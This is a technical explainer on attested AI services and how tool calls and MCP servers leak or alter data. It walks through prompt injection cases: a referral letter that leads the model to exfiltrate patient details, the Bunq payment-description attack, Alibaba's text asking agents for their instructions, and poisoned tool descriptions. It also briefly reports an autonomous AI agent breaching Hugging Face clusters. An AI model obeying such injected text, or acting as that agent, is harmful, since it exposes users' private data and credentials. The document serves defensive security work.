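# Tool plugins and external tool servers in attested AI services

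## What attestation proves about an AI service and what a tool call changes

An attested AI service runs a language model in hardware-isolated memory and lets each user check, before sending anything, which code will handle the request. Ordinary cloud software offers no such check, and whoever controls the machine can read a program's memory and change what the program does. Encrypting files or network traffic does not protect the data once the program has decrypted it for use. The simplest attested service takes in a prompt and returns an answer. Tools such as web search or a mail connector complicate this because they send data out of the protected memory and bring outside content back in.

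### One request to a chatbot without tools

Suppose a user wants to ask a chatbot about a blood test without letting the chatbot company or the cloud company that rents it servers read the question.

The chatbot's software runs in an *enclave*, which is memory that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change. The word here covers all such designs, including Intel's SGX, which isolates part of one program, and AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which isolate a whole virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains the AMD version. A small separate processor on the chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine, and the memory controller uses that key to encrypt the virtual machine's data before writing it to memory. The hypervisor, which is the cloud company's software for starting and scheduling virtual machines, never gets the key. It can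 still shut the virtual machine down at any time, so the design does not guarantee availability. Large models also need a GPU, so the protection has to extend to that chip.

Isolation alone does little for a remote user, who needs evidence from the hardware that an enclave exists. Bursell points out in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that a user who does not trust the operator has no reason to take the operator's word for it.

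As the chip loads the software, it computes a *measurement*, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration. AMD's chips do this one memory page at a time:

new digest = SHA-384(previous digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

Each digest depends on the one before it, so changing one byte or reordering the pages changes the final value. The measurement covers only what the chip loads at launch. It does not cover files that the system mounts later or code that it downloads, unless the measured code checks them. Tinfoil, a company that serves AI models from enclaves, has its configuration file checked this way. According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the kernel's start-up command, which the chip measures, contains the file's hash, and the boot process compares the file on disk with that hash. Settings that the measurement covers, directly or through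 such a hash, are *measured configuration*, which nobody can change without changing the measurement.

When the user's app connects, the software in the enclave requests an *attestation report* from the chip, a signed statement of about a kilobyte that contains the measurement, the firmware versions and 64 bytes that the software supplies. Those bytes typically hold the hash of a public key that the software has just generated. The chip signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fuses into the silicon, and AMD issues a certificate for that key.

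The app now checks that the certificates lead back to AMD, the signature is valid, debugging is off, and the firmware is recent enough. It also checks that the 64 bytes match the public key it received and that the measurement equals the *reference value*, the measurement the app expects. Tinfoil's client library runs its checks automatically and takes the reference value from what the company has published on GitHub and Sigstore, a public record of software signatures. The app encrypts the question only after every check passes, and only the enclave can decrypt it.

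The enclave can hide a request from the provider only if that encryption ends inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes an alternative in which the provider's front end decrypts the request and passes it to the enclave. In that design, the provider has already read the question by the time the enclave receives it.

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard terms for these roles. The *attester* is the system that produces evidence about itself, here the enclave and its chip. The *verifier* compares the evidence with reference values. The *relying party* uses the result to decide whether to send data. In the blood-test example, the user's app is both verifier and relying party, but a service can separate the two roles. Cohere, an AI company, offers a setup in which an outside service checks the CPU and GPU evidence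 and issues a signed token, which it renews periodically. A user who accepts the token trusts the outside service to have checked the evidence properly.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report supports three conclusions: the hardware is a genuine chip of a certain kind with certain firmware, the enclave started with exactly these bytes, and the software inside supplied this key. A dishonest operator therefore cannot swap in another program without changing the measurement.

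*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". The chip will measure and sign a program that copies every prompt to an advertiser just as it would one that keeps prompts private. The attestation report also does not show that the code is free of flaws. An attacker who exploits a bug after launch controls an enclave whose measurement has not changed.

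Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the published measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that users be able to trace their data through the code and see that the service uses it only for inference and keeps no accessible copy. Asad and colleagues note that confirming the measurement requires a build that is reproducible byte for byte, since one timestamp inside a binary is enough to break the match. Without tools, the list of components that receive readable data can be short. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* lists only attested enclaves, one for routing and others for the models, as recipients of readable data sent through its programming interface. The user can then check the code of every component that handles the text. The *trust boundary* encloses the components that can read or alter the user's data and whose code the relying party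 has verified.

### Physical attacks

All of this assumes that the signing key is secret, but someone who can open the server may be able to extract it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used second-hand equipment and simple soldering to build a probe for under $1,000 that sits between a server and its memory modules. The attack works because memory encryption on current server chips is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. The researchers matched repeated ciphertexts while an Intel machine produced a signature and recovered its attestation key, even though Intel listed the machine as fully up to date. They used that key to sign reports for software running outside any enclave. They also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation with evidence taken from a different computer, and extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected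 virtual machine on AMD's newer Zen 5 chips.

Intel and AMD treat such attacks as outside the scope of their products, and Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption. The remaining defence is physical security. *TEE Anchor* (2026) observes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better because the attacker has to install a device in the machine. But as Asad and colleagues point out, the company that houses the hardware is usually the same company whose hypervisor the design treats as hostile, so the user has to trust its technicians while distrusting its software. Some services now add evidence that the machine is in a known cloud facility.

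Attackers do not always need physical access. Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. With that secret, an attacker can forge reports for any firmware version on an affected chip. A patch has closed the initial entry point, but the case is a reason to check which processor generation a service runs on.

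### Tools, plugins and the Model Context Protocol

A language model only produces text. To search the web or send an email, it outputs a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. A *tool* is a function that the model can call this way. A *plugin* is a package that adds tools to a service, and a *tool server* is a program, often run by another company, that offers tools over a network.

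The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the usual standard for connecting AI applications to tool servers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). By July 2026, MCP's developer kits had passed 400 million monthly downloads, and Claude's directory listed more than 950 servers (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

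The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol describes three components. The *host* is the application that coordinates the model, holds the conversation and enforces permissions. For each server, the host creates a *client* that communicates only with that server. The *server* provides the tools. In an attested chatbot, the host and its clients can run inside the enclave with the model, but the server usually runs elsewhere.

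Suppose the user with the blood test mentions being 71 and taking sertraline, and asks why the sodium reading is low. The chatbot has a web search tool on another company's server. The call uses the messages in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and runs as follows.

1. The host asks the server for its tools. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in plain language and the parameters that it accepts, and the host puts these into the model's context. **Data crosses the trust boundary inward**, before the model has called anything.
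2. The model picks the search tool and writes the arguments, perhaps "sertraline low sodium age 71". This happens inside the enclave.
3. The host sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server. **Data crosses outward.**
4. The server runs the search. It may keep a log or pass the query to further companies, and the chatbot's attestation report covers none of that.
5. The server returns a result, which can contain text, images or links. **Data crosses inward.** The server may instead ask for more information, such as a username, and the host's reply is another outward crossing.
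6. The host adds the result to the model's context, next to the user's own words. The model then answers or calls another tool.

The user's original check remains valid because the enclave still holds the same code and key, but a line about the user's age, medicine and symptoms is now on a computer that the user has never verified. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) draws the same boundary: the model, its memory, its credentials and the checks on its tool calls can share one enclave, while external tools and interfaces remain outside it. MCP also allows a server to run as a local process. If that process is inside the enclave, steps 3 and 5 do not cross its boundary, at least until the tool itself needs the internet.

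One of MCP's design principles is that a server should not see the whole conversation. The host keeps the history, but the model writes the tool call arguments, and the message format doesn't stop it from putting half the conversation into a search query.

### Who can do harm, before and after tools

| Party | Does the enclave protect the user without tools? | And with tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Yes, apart from physical attacks, shutdowns, and the size and timing of messages | Yes inside the enclave; no on an ordinary machine that hosts a tool |
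| Service operator | Yes, if someone has inspected the measured code | Only if the inspection also covers the tools and their destinations |
| Network | Yes, apart from size and timing | Only where each tool connection has its own encryption |
| Tool provider | Not involved | No |
| Author of content that a tool returns | Not involved | No |

The cloud operator learns something even when the enclave works perfectly. Xie and colleagues list what the host machine can still observe about their own attested relay, including message lengths, timing and the addresses that the enclave contacts. When the service uses tools, those addresses include the tool servers. If the enclave connects to a pharmacy database straight after a question, the operator can infer something about the question.

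The service operator, the company that writes and deploys the chatbot, is harder to judge. An inspector can treat almost any connection to an outside party as suspicious if the chatbot has no tools, but a chatbot with tools legitimately needs such connections, and the operator chooses where they lead. If the measured configuration doesn't include the list of tools, the operator can add its own tool after users have verified the service without changing the measurement.

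Ordinary TLS encrypts the arguments in transit. It identifies the server by name but gives no evidence about the code the server runs. Attested TLS addresses this gap by tying the connection to an attestation report. MCP also lets a server mark arguments to be copied into HTTP headers, so that load balancers and proxies can route requests without opening the message body. The specification advises tool developers against marking passwords or personal data this way, but leaves the choice to them.

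The tool provider receives the arguments in readable form because it cannot act on them otherwise. The key principles of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) require the host to get the user's explicit consent before exposing user data to a server. In an attested service, an inspector can confirm from the source code that the host asks for this consent, but cannot check what the provider does with the data afterwards. Even cMCP, an open-source project that puts the policy check for tool calls inside an enclave, covered only its own side of the call in July 2026. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) lists attestation of the tool server itself as later work.

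The author of a web page or an email can influence the model without having a relationship with any of these companies. *Prompt injection* is text in a document, web page or tool result that the model treats as an instruction. The enclave doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees that the intended code runs on whatever input arrives, including hostile text. Forough and colleagues describe how an attacker can use one retrieved document to take over an agent's planning and redirect its tool calls to addresses the attacker controls. For example, a page retrieved by the search tool can change what the mail tool sends.

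## Mapping the tool calls and the ways they leak or alter data

Text from one tool can change what the model does with another, so judging any tool on its own is risky. The first step is to list every tool in the service, where each one sends data, and who can write the text it returns.

### What to record about each tool

The inventory needs one entry per tool. One entry per tool server is too coarse, because a single mail server may offer both a search of the inbox and a function that sends messages. Each entry records:

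- where the tool's code runs, whether in the assistant's own enclave, in another company's enclave or on an ordinary machine;
- who operates it, meaning the company whose staff can change the code;
- what the arguments can contain (a parameter that accepts one of five department names can carry very little, while a free-text field has room for a patient's whole history);
- what comes back and who can write it, counting the tool's description and any further requests from the server as well as its results;
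- which credentials it holds, such as passwords, API keys or access tokens, and what a thief could do with them;
- which services it contacts in turn.

The map is more useful if it records the worst thing the model could put in a call's arguments, which may be far from what the developer had in mind.

The host's configuration, the tool definitions and the source code supply most of this, but the list of onward contacts often depends on what a provider tells its customers. A test by the security company Dragos, described in Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), shows how incomplete that information can be. Dragos put canary tokens into two million prompts to AI providers. A canary token is a fake secret, such as a web link or a password, that appears in only one place, so anyone who uses it must have read the prompt that contained it. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops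 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), a routing service quietly forwarded some of its traffic to an AI marketplace, where a seller logged a prompt containing a planted key and later tried the key. Even a careful customer's inventory would have omitted the seller, because the customer knew only about the router.

### Four classes of tool

A tool's class depends on where its readable data can end up, which is not always where its code runs.

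A tool *inside the enclave* runs code covered by the assistant's measurement and has no network access, so its calls never cross the trust boundary. A tool *in another attested enclave* runs on a different machine, but the relying party can verify the code there and extend the trust boundary around it. With a tool *at a known but unattested provider*, a certificate and a contract identify the company, but nothing proves what its software does with the data. A tool *able to reach any address* has no fixed recipient, because the model picks the destination during the conversation, or an outsider picks it by influencing the model.

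A tool that sends data to several places belongs to the weakest class among them. A code interpreter that runs in the enclave but can download packages from the internet does not count as inside the enclave. If a database in an attested enclave sends error reports to an ordinary logging company, it counts as a tool at an unattested provider for the data in those reports.

### The clinic's assistant

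The example from here on is a clinic whose doctors use an attested assistant. A software vendor operates the assistant and runs the model, the host and the MCP clients in one enclave. The assistant has four tools: a code interpreter for calculations and charts, a store of patient records, a commercial web search and a fetcher that retrieves any web page by its address.

| | Code interpreter | Record store | Web search | Page fetcher |
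|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The assistant's enclave | Another company's enclave | The search company's ordinary servers | The assistant's enclave, but it contacts any web server |
| Operator | The vendor | The records company | The search company | The vendor runs the fetcher; anyone can run the site |
| Arguments can contain | A program, with any patient data the model copies into it | Patient identifiers, queries, new notes | A search phrase, possibly with age, medicines and symptoms | A web address, with any text the model adds to it |
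| What comes back | Output, files, error messages | Records, including letters from outside the clinic | Titles, extracts and links that strangers wrote | A whole page that a stranger wrote |
| Credentials | None | An access token for the clinic's records | An API key billed to the vendor | None |
| Contacts in turn | None | The records company's backup storage | Possibly other search indexes | Any site the page redirects to |
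| Class | Inside the enclave | In another attested enclave | At a known but unattested provider | Able to reach any address |

Some leaks appear only when you read the columns together. Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of a referral letter in a patient's record. The letter came from outside the clinic and contains an instruction to open a certain web page with the patient's details added to the address. The record store and the page fetcher both work correctly, but the model follows the instruction, and the page's owner finds the patient's details in the web server log.

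It helps to mark each tool by whether it brings in private data, brings in strangers' text or sends data out. The record store brings in both private data and strangers' text. The web search and the page fetcher bring in strangers' text and send data out. The code interpreter does none of these, though a hostile instruction could cause it to re-encode patient data so that a filter on outgoing traffic no longer detects it.

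### Prompt injection

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tested whether MCP makes it easier to attack models with hostile text. They adapted 710 attack scenarios from two test collections, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote 137 more aimed at MCP itself. They ran the scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, with tool servers for files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, plus one deliberately hostile server. For comparison, they offered the models the same tools as direct function calls without MCP, and kept the injected text, prompting and network delay the same.

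Overall, attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time without MCP and 52.8% with it. Hostile text in a file or record worked 31.2% of the time without MCP and 47.8% with it. The rate rose from 28.4% to 52.1% for manipulated tool results, and from 19.7% to 61.3% for attacks that spread from one server's tools to another's. The paper's abstract gives the increase as "23-41%", but these are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smallest increase, 16.6 points for files and records.

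Maloyan and Namiot attribute the spread of attacks between servers to the host putting every server's output into one context without tracking where it came from. That explains why such attacks work, but it explains the gap between tool servers and direct function calls less well, since an application that uses those calls usually puts all its results into one context too. The finding that more servers meant more successful attacks is less open to doubt. With one hostile server connected, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server and 78.3% when it was one of five.

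When the researchers also told the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, attacks across servers still succeeded 47.2% of the time. Blocking all such flows in software cut the rate to 8.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed fell from 94.2% to 61.8%. In the clinic, a strict block would stop the assistant from searching the web for a medicine it had just found in a patient's record, and such searches are a large part of why the clinic wants the assistant. When users were asked to approve each flow, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and the assistant completed 87.4% of tasks. Maloyan and Namiot built that option into AttestMCP, their proposed extension to the protocol, but warn that users who see many such prompts may start to approve them out of habit.

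Another attack that Maloyan and Namiot tested bears on the "what comes back" entry. It uses MCP's sampling feature, in which a server asks the host's model to generate text. The server can label its request as if it came from the user, and none of the three host applications they examined showed users the difference. These attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time. The study covers the December 2024 specification, which later revisions have replaced, so an inventory should record whether the host in use still accepts sampling requests.

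Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPSecBench*, tested newer models. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they ran 17 types of attack 15 times each against Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the code editor Cursor on its default settings. These are the success rates for the attacks closest to the clinic's situation, with no added defences:

| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
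|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in the prompt itself | 0% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Prompt injection through a server's content | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Data theft by a malicious server | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool that changes after approval | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Hidden instructions in a tool description | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool that interferes with another tool | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Tool or server with a copied name | 100% | 100% | 100% |

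The low figures for injection through a server's content mostly reflect technical failures, such as missing files, rather than refusals by the model. Yang and colleagues counted the two separately. All 15 attempts on GPT-4.1 were technical failures. On Claude Desktop, five attempts succeeded, the model refused two, and eight failed for technical reasons. The sample is also small, so even the result in the first row, where Claude Desktop refused all 15 attempts, is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%.

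Stronger models than any of these were in use by late 2026, so the two studies are better evidence of which kinds of attack can work than of how often they would work today. The difference between the rows still shows that models had learned to refuse some hostile prompts but had little to refuse when a tool misbehaved behind a normal-looking interface.

An attacker can deliver hostile text to a bank's AI assistant without access to the bank's systems. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a controlled demonstration at Bunq, a bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme work for the security company Blue41, which sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a fake request to log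 in again, inside the bank's own app. Bunq has since fixed the problem.

Attestation would not have helped Bunq's customers. The assistant ran the intended code on genuine data, so its measurement would have been correct. The bank had filters against prompt injection, but they missed this text because it resembled an ordinary payment description. Blue41 recommends leaving such fields out of the model's context unless they are needed to answer the question, restricting the links that the assistant can produce, and monitoring its behaviour. Blue41 sells the monitoring, but the first two measures don't require buying a product. In the clinic's inventory, the equivalent of the payment description is any field in the record store that someone outside the clinic can fill in.

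### Malicious or altered tool servers

In September 2025 someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. It let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a mail delivery company that had no connection with the package. Postmark's *Security Alert* says the impostor released 15 versions to build trust, then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the harmful version to two days later. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, added an entry for the package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September.

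Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, estimated that it affected about 1,500 installations a week. Koi also pointed out that the assistant had no way to detect the extra recipient. The tool sent the email and reported success, and the data the model received never included that recipient.

Attestation could have helped here if the plugin had run inside an enclave and the measurement had covered a fixed version of it. The update would then have changed the measurement, and apps expecting the old value would have refused to connect until someone approved a new one. A reviewer could have found the harmful change, which ThaiCERT describes as a single added line. But if the operator had approved the update without reading it, the backdoored plugin would have had a valid attestation report. Limiting network destinations would probably not have caught the backdoor, because a hidden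 copy travels through the same mail service as the original message.

Installation habits make this kind of substitution easier. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% contained instructions to run code directly from a GitHub URL with no integrity check.

A genuine server can also send hostile text. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer's ordinary queries to Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider, began to fail in early December. Some returned a long block of English text addressed to the AI agent making the query, with a request for the user's login name and email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own instructions and permitted tools. The developer confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba's own domain. On 2 December the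 company confirmed that it had sent the text as a measure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. There is no evidence that any agent supplied the information.

The web search in the clinic's inventory is in the same class as Alibaba's service, with a known provider, a valid certificate and unverified code. Attesting Alibaba's server would not have blocked the text, since the company sent it on purpose, but it could have exposed the practice earlier if the company had also published the source code. The text included a false claim that the service needed a "client attestation payload". Real attestation takes place in the software that sets up the connection, and the model never has to write any part of it, so a host can safely treat any such request in a tool result as hostile.

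Alibaba's text came from the server itself, but a third party on the network can do similar damage if the connection is weak. Yang and colleagues tried two attacks on the connection in controlled conditions, and both succeeded every time on all three platforms. They attribute this to MCP having no security mechanism of its own at that level, which leaves protection to whoever builds the host and server.

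### Misleading tool descriptions

The model uses tool descriptions to choose tools and fill in their arguments, so a description can do harm even if the model never calls that tool. Researchers call hidden instructions in a description *tool poisoning*. In the clinic, a poisoned description for the web search could tell the model to include the patient's full name and date of birth in every query "for accuracy". The model would add them, the search would still work, and the search company would receive both.

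In the tests by Yang and colleagues, tool poisoning succeeded in all 15 attempts on each platform. So did the simpler trick of giving a hostile tool or server the name of a trusted one. *Tool shadowing*, in which one tool interferes with the use of another, succeeded in only one of 15 attempts on Cursor.

Yang and colleagues also tested two published defences that inspect tool calls as they happen. Averaged over 11 types of attack, the first stopped 17.9% of attacks and the second 28.9%. The second does not cover two of the types, including tool poisoning, and these were counted as zero in its average. The first stopped only 4.4% of tool poisoning attacks. Results depended heavily on the host application. One defence cut data theft by a malicious server from 100% to zero on Claude Desktop but made no difference on Cursor.

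Maloyan and Namiot note that a tool server declares its own capabilities when it connects, and that in the version they studied, the client cannot check them against any authority. Attestation partly solves this problem. If the server's description of its capabilities is part of its measured code, a reviewer can read the same words that the model will receive, and the operator cannot quietly change them for one customer. The reviewer still has to decide whether the description is accurate.

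### Stolen credentials

A stolen credential lets a thief directly use the service behind the assistant. In the largest of the three breaches Dragos found, the stolen material included a couple of hundred planted keys for Amazon's cloud, each sent in one request to one provider. The Hacker News reports that the thief tried some of them within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and attempted to create new users to keep access. None of the three providers knew of the theft until the researchers told them. Some of the stolen requests carried a "Zero Data Retention" flag, which is supposed to mean that the provider never stores the prompt.

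These companies host models, not tools, but a tool provider that receives readable arguments is in the same position. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, which suggests that the attacker copied traffic as it arrived. An enclave would have protected those requests only if they had been decrypted inside it rather than at an ordinary front end.

File-processing tools create a different risk, because a file can carry code. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of its data-processing machines in July 2026. The attacker, an autonomous AI agent system, collected cloud credentials from the machine and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Attesting the machine would not have stopped this, since it started with the right software. How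 far the attacker could go depended on what the machine's credentials gave access to.

The clinic's code interpreter also processes files, so "none" is the most valuable entry in its column. The record store does need an access token, which is safest in the host. The host can attach the token after the model has written the arguments. Hostile text then cannot make the model output the token, because the token never enters the model's context.

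### Breaches of services that run in enclaves

The record store rates best among the remote tools in the inventory because the clinic can verify its code. In November 2026 an attacker broke into a service of that kind run by NEAR AI, which sells access to models that run in enclaves. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) traces the breach to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that runs the models. The attacker gained control of one server and could have observed the requests on it on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. From there the attacker reached other systems and downloaded account details of about 100 users. The attacker also accessed 18 customers' AI agents, with their chat histories, settings and logs. Those agents ran on an older system outside any enclave.

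A tool server could be breached in the same way, though this breach did not involve one. Attestation did not protect the requests inside the enclave, because the flaw was in code that the measurement already covered. NEAR AI acknowledges this and has fixed the flaw on all its servers. An enclave might have protected the 18 agents' data, but only if the attacker had not also found a flaw in the enclave's software.

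Publishing the code nearly prevented the breach. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, found that teemoon, a small company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had been reviewing each software release since July. By August its reviewers had flagged that SGLang's administrative functions required no password. They missed the two other weaknesses that the attacker needed, and nobody fixed the one they had found. Miller adds that volunteers do most such reviews, and knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the shared software that several of these services run on.

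Phala, another company that runs models in enclaves, had two incidents in 2026 that raise separate questions for the clinic. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that on 1 June an attacker used a bug in the company's management interface to change virtual machines belonging to other customers. Attestation can help with this if the client keeps checking reports after the day of purchase. If an attacker changes measured code or configuration, the next report will not match the reference value, and a client that checks it will refuse to connect.

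The Dragos test revealed the second incident. Miller says Phala was apparently one of the three breached providers and found that the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. Miller thinks proper use of the enclave should have stopped the attack. The clinic therefore has to find out whether the record store has such a mode and whether switching it on would change the attestation report. If the report would not change, the records company could pass every check while handling patient data without the enclave's protection.

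## Running a tool inside the attested environment

The clinic's code interpreter shares an enclave with the model, so it can run calculations on a patient's blood results without sending anything to another company. The vendor could run more tools this way if it can bring everything those tools need into the enclave. It also has to prevent a faulty tool from accessing the model or other patients' data.

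### Which tools can move inside

Code execution, document parsing and local retrieval suit the enclave best. A parser turns a scanned referral letter into text. Local retrieval searches a collection that the service stores itself, such as the clinic's treatment guidelines. Both exchange data only with the host, and the vendor can load their code and reference files beforehand. Tinfoil lists document conversion among the features of its attested service. According to its FAQ, the company sees none of its customers' uploaded files, tool-call contents or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a retrieval system compares to find texts with similar meanings.

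Local retrieval is harder if the collection has to survive a restart. Forough and colleagues found that all deployed confidential-computing frameworks leave long-term stores of embeddings unprotected. The enclave has to encrypt the index before saving it and check that any copy it loads is current. Without that check, the cloud operator could restore last year's index, and the assistant would quote a withdrawn dosage while its attestation report stayed valid.

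Other tools cannot move into the enclave because they depend on outside data or have to act on outside systems. A search company's index covers the live web and changes constantly. A mail tool has to deliver a message to someone else's server, and a payment tool has to change a bank's records. The vendor can run the client code for such tools in the enclave, which protects the credentials, but the query, message or payment order still leaves the enclave.

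When the outside data is small and changes slowly, the vendor could keep a local copy and search that instead. For example, the vendor could download a complete database of drug interactions every month, and the publisher would never learn which medicines a doctor looked up.

### Separating the tool from the model

Moving a tool inside adds its code, and every library it uses, to the code that the relying party must trust. Suppose the parser has a memory bug and a crafted referral letter exploits it. If the parser ran on a separate machine, the attacker would get the letters it handles. If it ran in the assistant's enclave, the attacker might also reach other doctors' conversations and the access token for the record store. The measurement would stay the same, as it did in the November breach at NEAR AI.

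By default, the hardware does little to contain such an attack. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, point out that a confidential virtual machine keeps the cloud company out but runs all the code inside at the same hardware privilege level. The virtual machine's operating system still separates programs, but one flaw in it can expose everything. Intel's SGX can put a smaller enclave around a single component, but Forough and colleagues consider it cumbersome for a whole agent because it has limited memory and doesn't protect GPUs.

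The vendor therefore needs a *sandbox*, which restricts what a program can read, change or contact. *SideKernel* (2026) sorts sandboxes by where their boundary lies:

- **Shared kernel.** The tool runs on the same operating system kernel as everything else, with restrictions that the kernel enforces. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a sandbox of this type that limits a program's files, network access and system calls without needing administrator rights. They designed it for developers' machines, not for enclaves.
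- **Language runtime.** The tool runs inside another program that controls what it can do. WebAssembly, a portable code format, works this way.
- **Separate kernel.** The tool gets a small virtual machine of its own. Firecracker, which *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes as booting in the low hundreds of milliseconds, is an example. To use one here, the vendor has to check that its confidential virtual machine can run another virtual machine inside itself.

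IronClaw, an agent that runs in an enclave, uses the language-runtime approach. Its maker, NEAR AI, advertises a WebAssembly sandbox for every tool, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the sandbox as covering only tools that IronClaw calls directly, not those behind an MCP server. The paper also warns that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection if a tool can open an unrestricted command shell, call an unsandboxed helper or use an unfiltered channel.

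Giving every agent or tool its own confidential virtual machine would separate them more strongly. But Bodea and colleagues measured a boot time of 18.12 seconds for each machine, and an AMD server can run only about 500 at once. Their system, Omega, puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine and divides it internally.

### How Omega divides an enclave

AMD's SEV-SNP lets a virtual machine divide its memory among four privilege levels. *The Road to Trust* (2024) explains that code at a higher level can set, page by page, what a lower level may access. The virtual machine has to ask the hypervisor to switch levels. A hostile hypervisor can therefore stall the system, but it cannot grant a lower level access to protected pages.

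Omega's design uses three of the levels:

- **Level 0**, the most privileged, contains a *trusted monitor* that sets the memory permissions and measures the software that loads after it.
- **Level 1** contains the platform, which handles the network, storage and GPU, and the *orchestrator*, which starts agents and checks their calls.
- **Level 2** contains the agents and the service that runs the language model.

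A compromised agent cannot read the memory of levels 0 and 1. Two agents at level 2 have the same hardware privileges, so the platform separates them with page tables, as an ordinary operating system would. *Cabin* (2024) had already used the less privileged levels to confine untrusted programs, but it relies on the virtual machine's whole operating system being trustworthy. Omega also requires trust in a lot of software, since its platform uses Linux and its orchestrator is a Python program.

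Agents have no direct access to the network. A tool call goes through these steps:

1. The agent passes an MCP message to the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator extracts the destination, the function name and the arguments, and compares them with a policy. This happens at level 1, where the agent cannot read, change or skip the check.
3. If the policy permits the call, the platform sends the message. If not, the agent receives an error and can try something else.

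The tools in Omega's examples are MCP servers outside the agents. The vendor could package a code interpreter or parser as an agent at level 2 and get the same confinement, but Bodea and colleagues did not test this.

### A policy for a payment tool

The company that supplies an agent writes a policy template, and the user sends the actual values with the request. Omega translates the result into rules for Open Policy Agent, an existing open-source policy engine. This policy governs money transfers:

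```
servers_allowlist := []
p :- endpointIs(s)
     ∧ isInList(s, servers_allowlist)
     ∧ functionIs("transfer")
     ∧ userAllows("transfer")
```

- `servers_allowlist := []` creates the list of permitted tool servers. It is empty in the template, and if nobody fills it in, the policy permits no transfers at all.
- `p :- endpointIs(s)` begins a rule named `p`. The sign `:-` means "holds if", and the condition takes the call's destination as `s`.
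- `isInList(s, servers_allowlist)` requires that destination to be on the list.
- `functionIs("transfer")` limits the rule to the transfer function. Omega refuses any tool that no rule permits.
- `userAllows("transfer")` asks the user for permission.

`∧` means "and", so all the conditions must hold. Bodea and colleagues wrote the policy for an attack in which hostile text includes an instruction to add 1,000 to every transfer. The user asks to send $125, and the model requests $1,125. The server and function are both correct, so only the last condition can stop the payment, and only if the user notices the amount. That condition specifies the function but not its arguments, so the policy alone doesn't guarantee that the user sees the amount. The policy language can also compare argument values and count calls, so a stricter policy could cap the amount.

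Omega keeps an append-only log for each application that records every agent launch, model request, tool call, policy decision and result. The cloud company controls the log's storage, so Omega encrypts each entry in a way that exposes changes. It also adds a number from a counter that only increases, which lets it detect an old copy of the log. The user receives the relevant entries with each result, and an outside auditor can check them too.

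*Tracekit Box* describes a log that relies less on the system that wrote it. A hash links each entry to the previous one, and a further hash summarises many entries. Independent witnesses can sign that summary, and the operator then cannot rewrite the entries it covers without contradicting their signatures.

### What Omega attests

The chip measures the trusted monitor at launch. The monitor measures the firmware and the platform as they load, and stops the boot if either differs from the monitor's built-in reference values. When a user first connects, the attestation report includes a random number the user sent, a hash of the GPU's own report, and a hash of a fresh public key. The user checks all this once.

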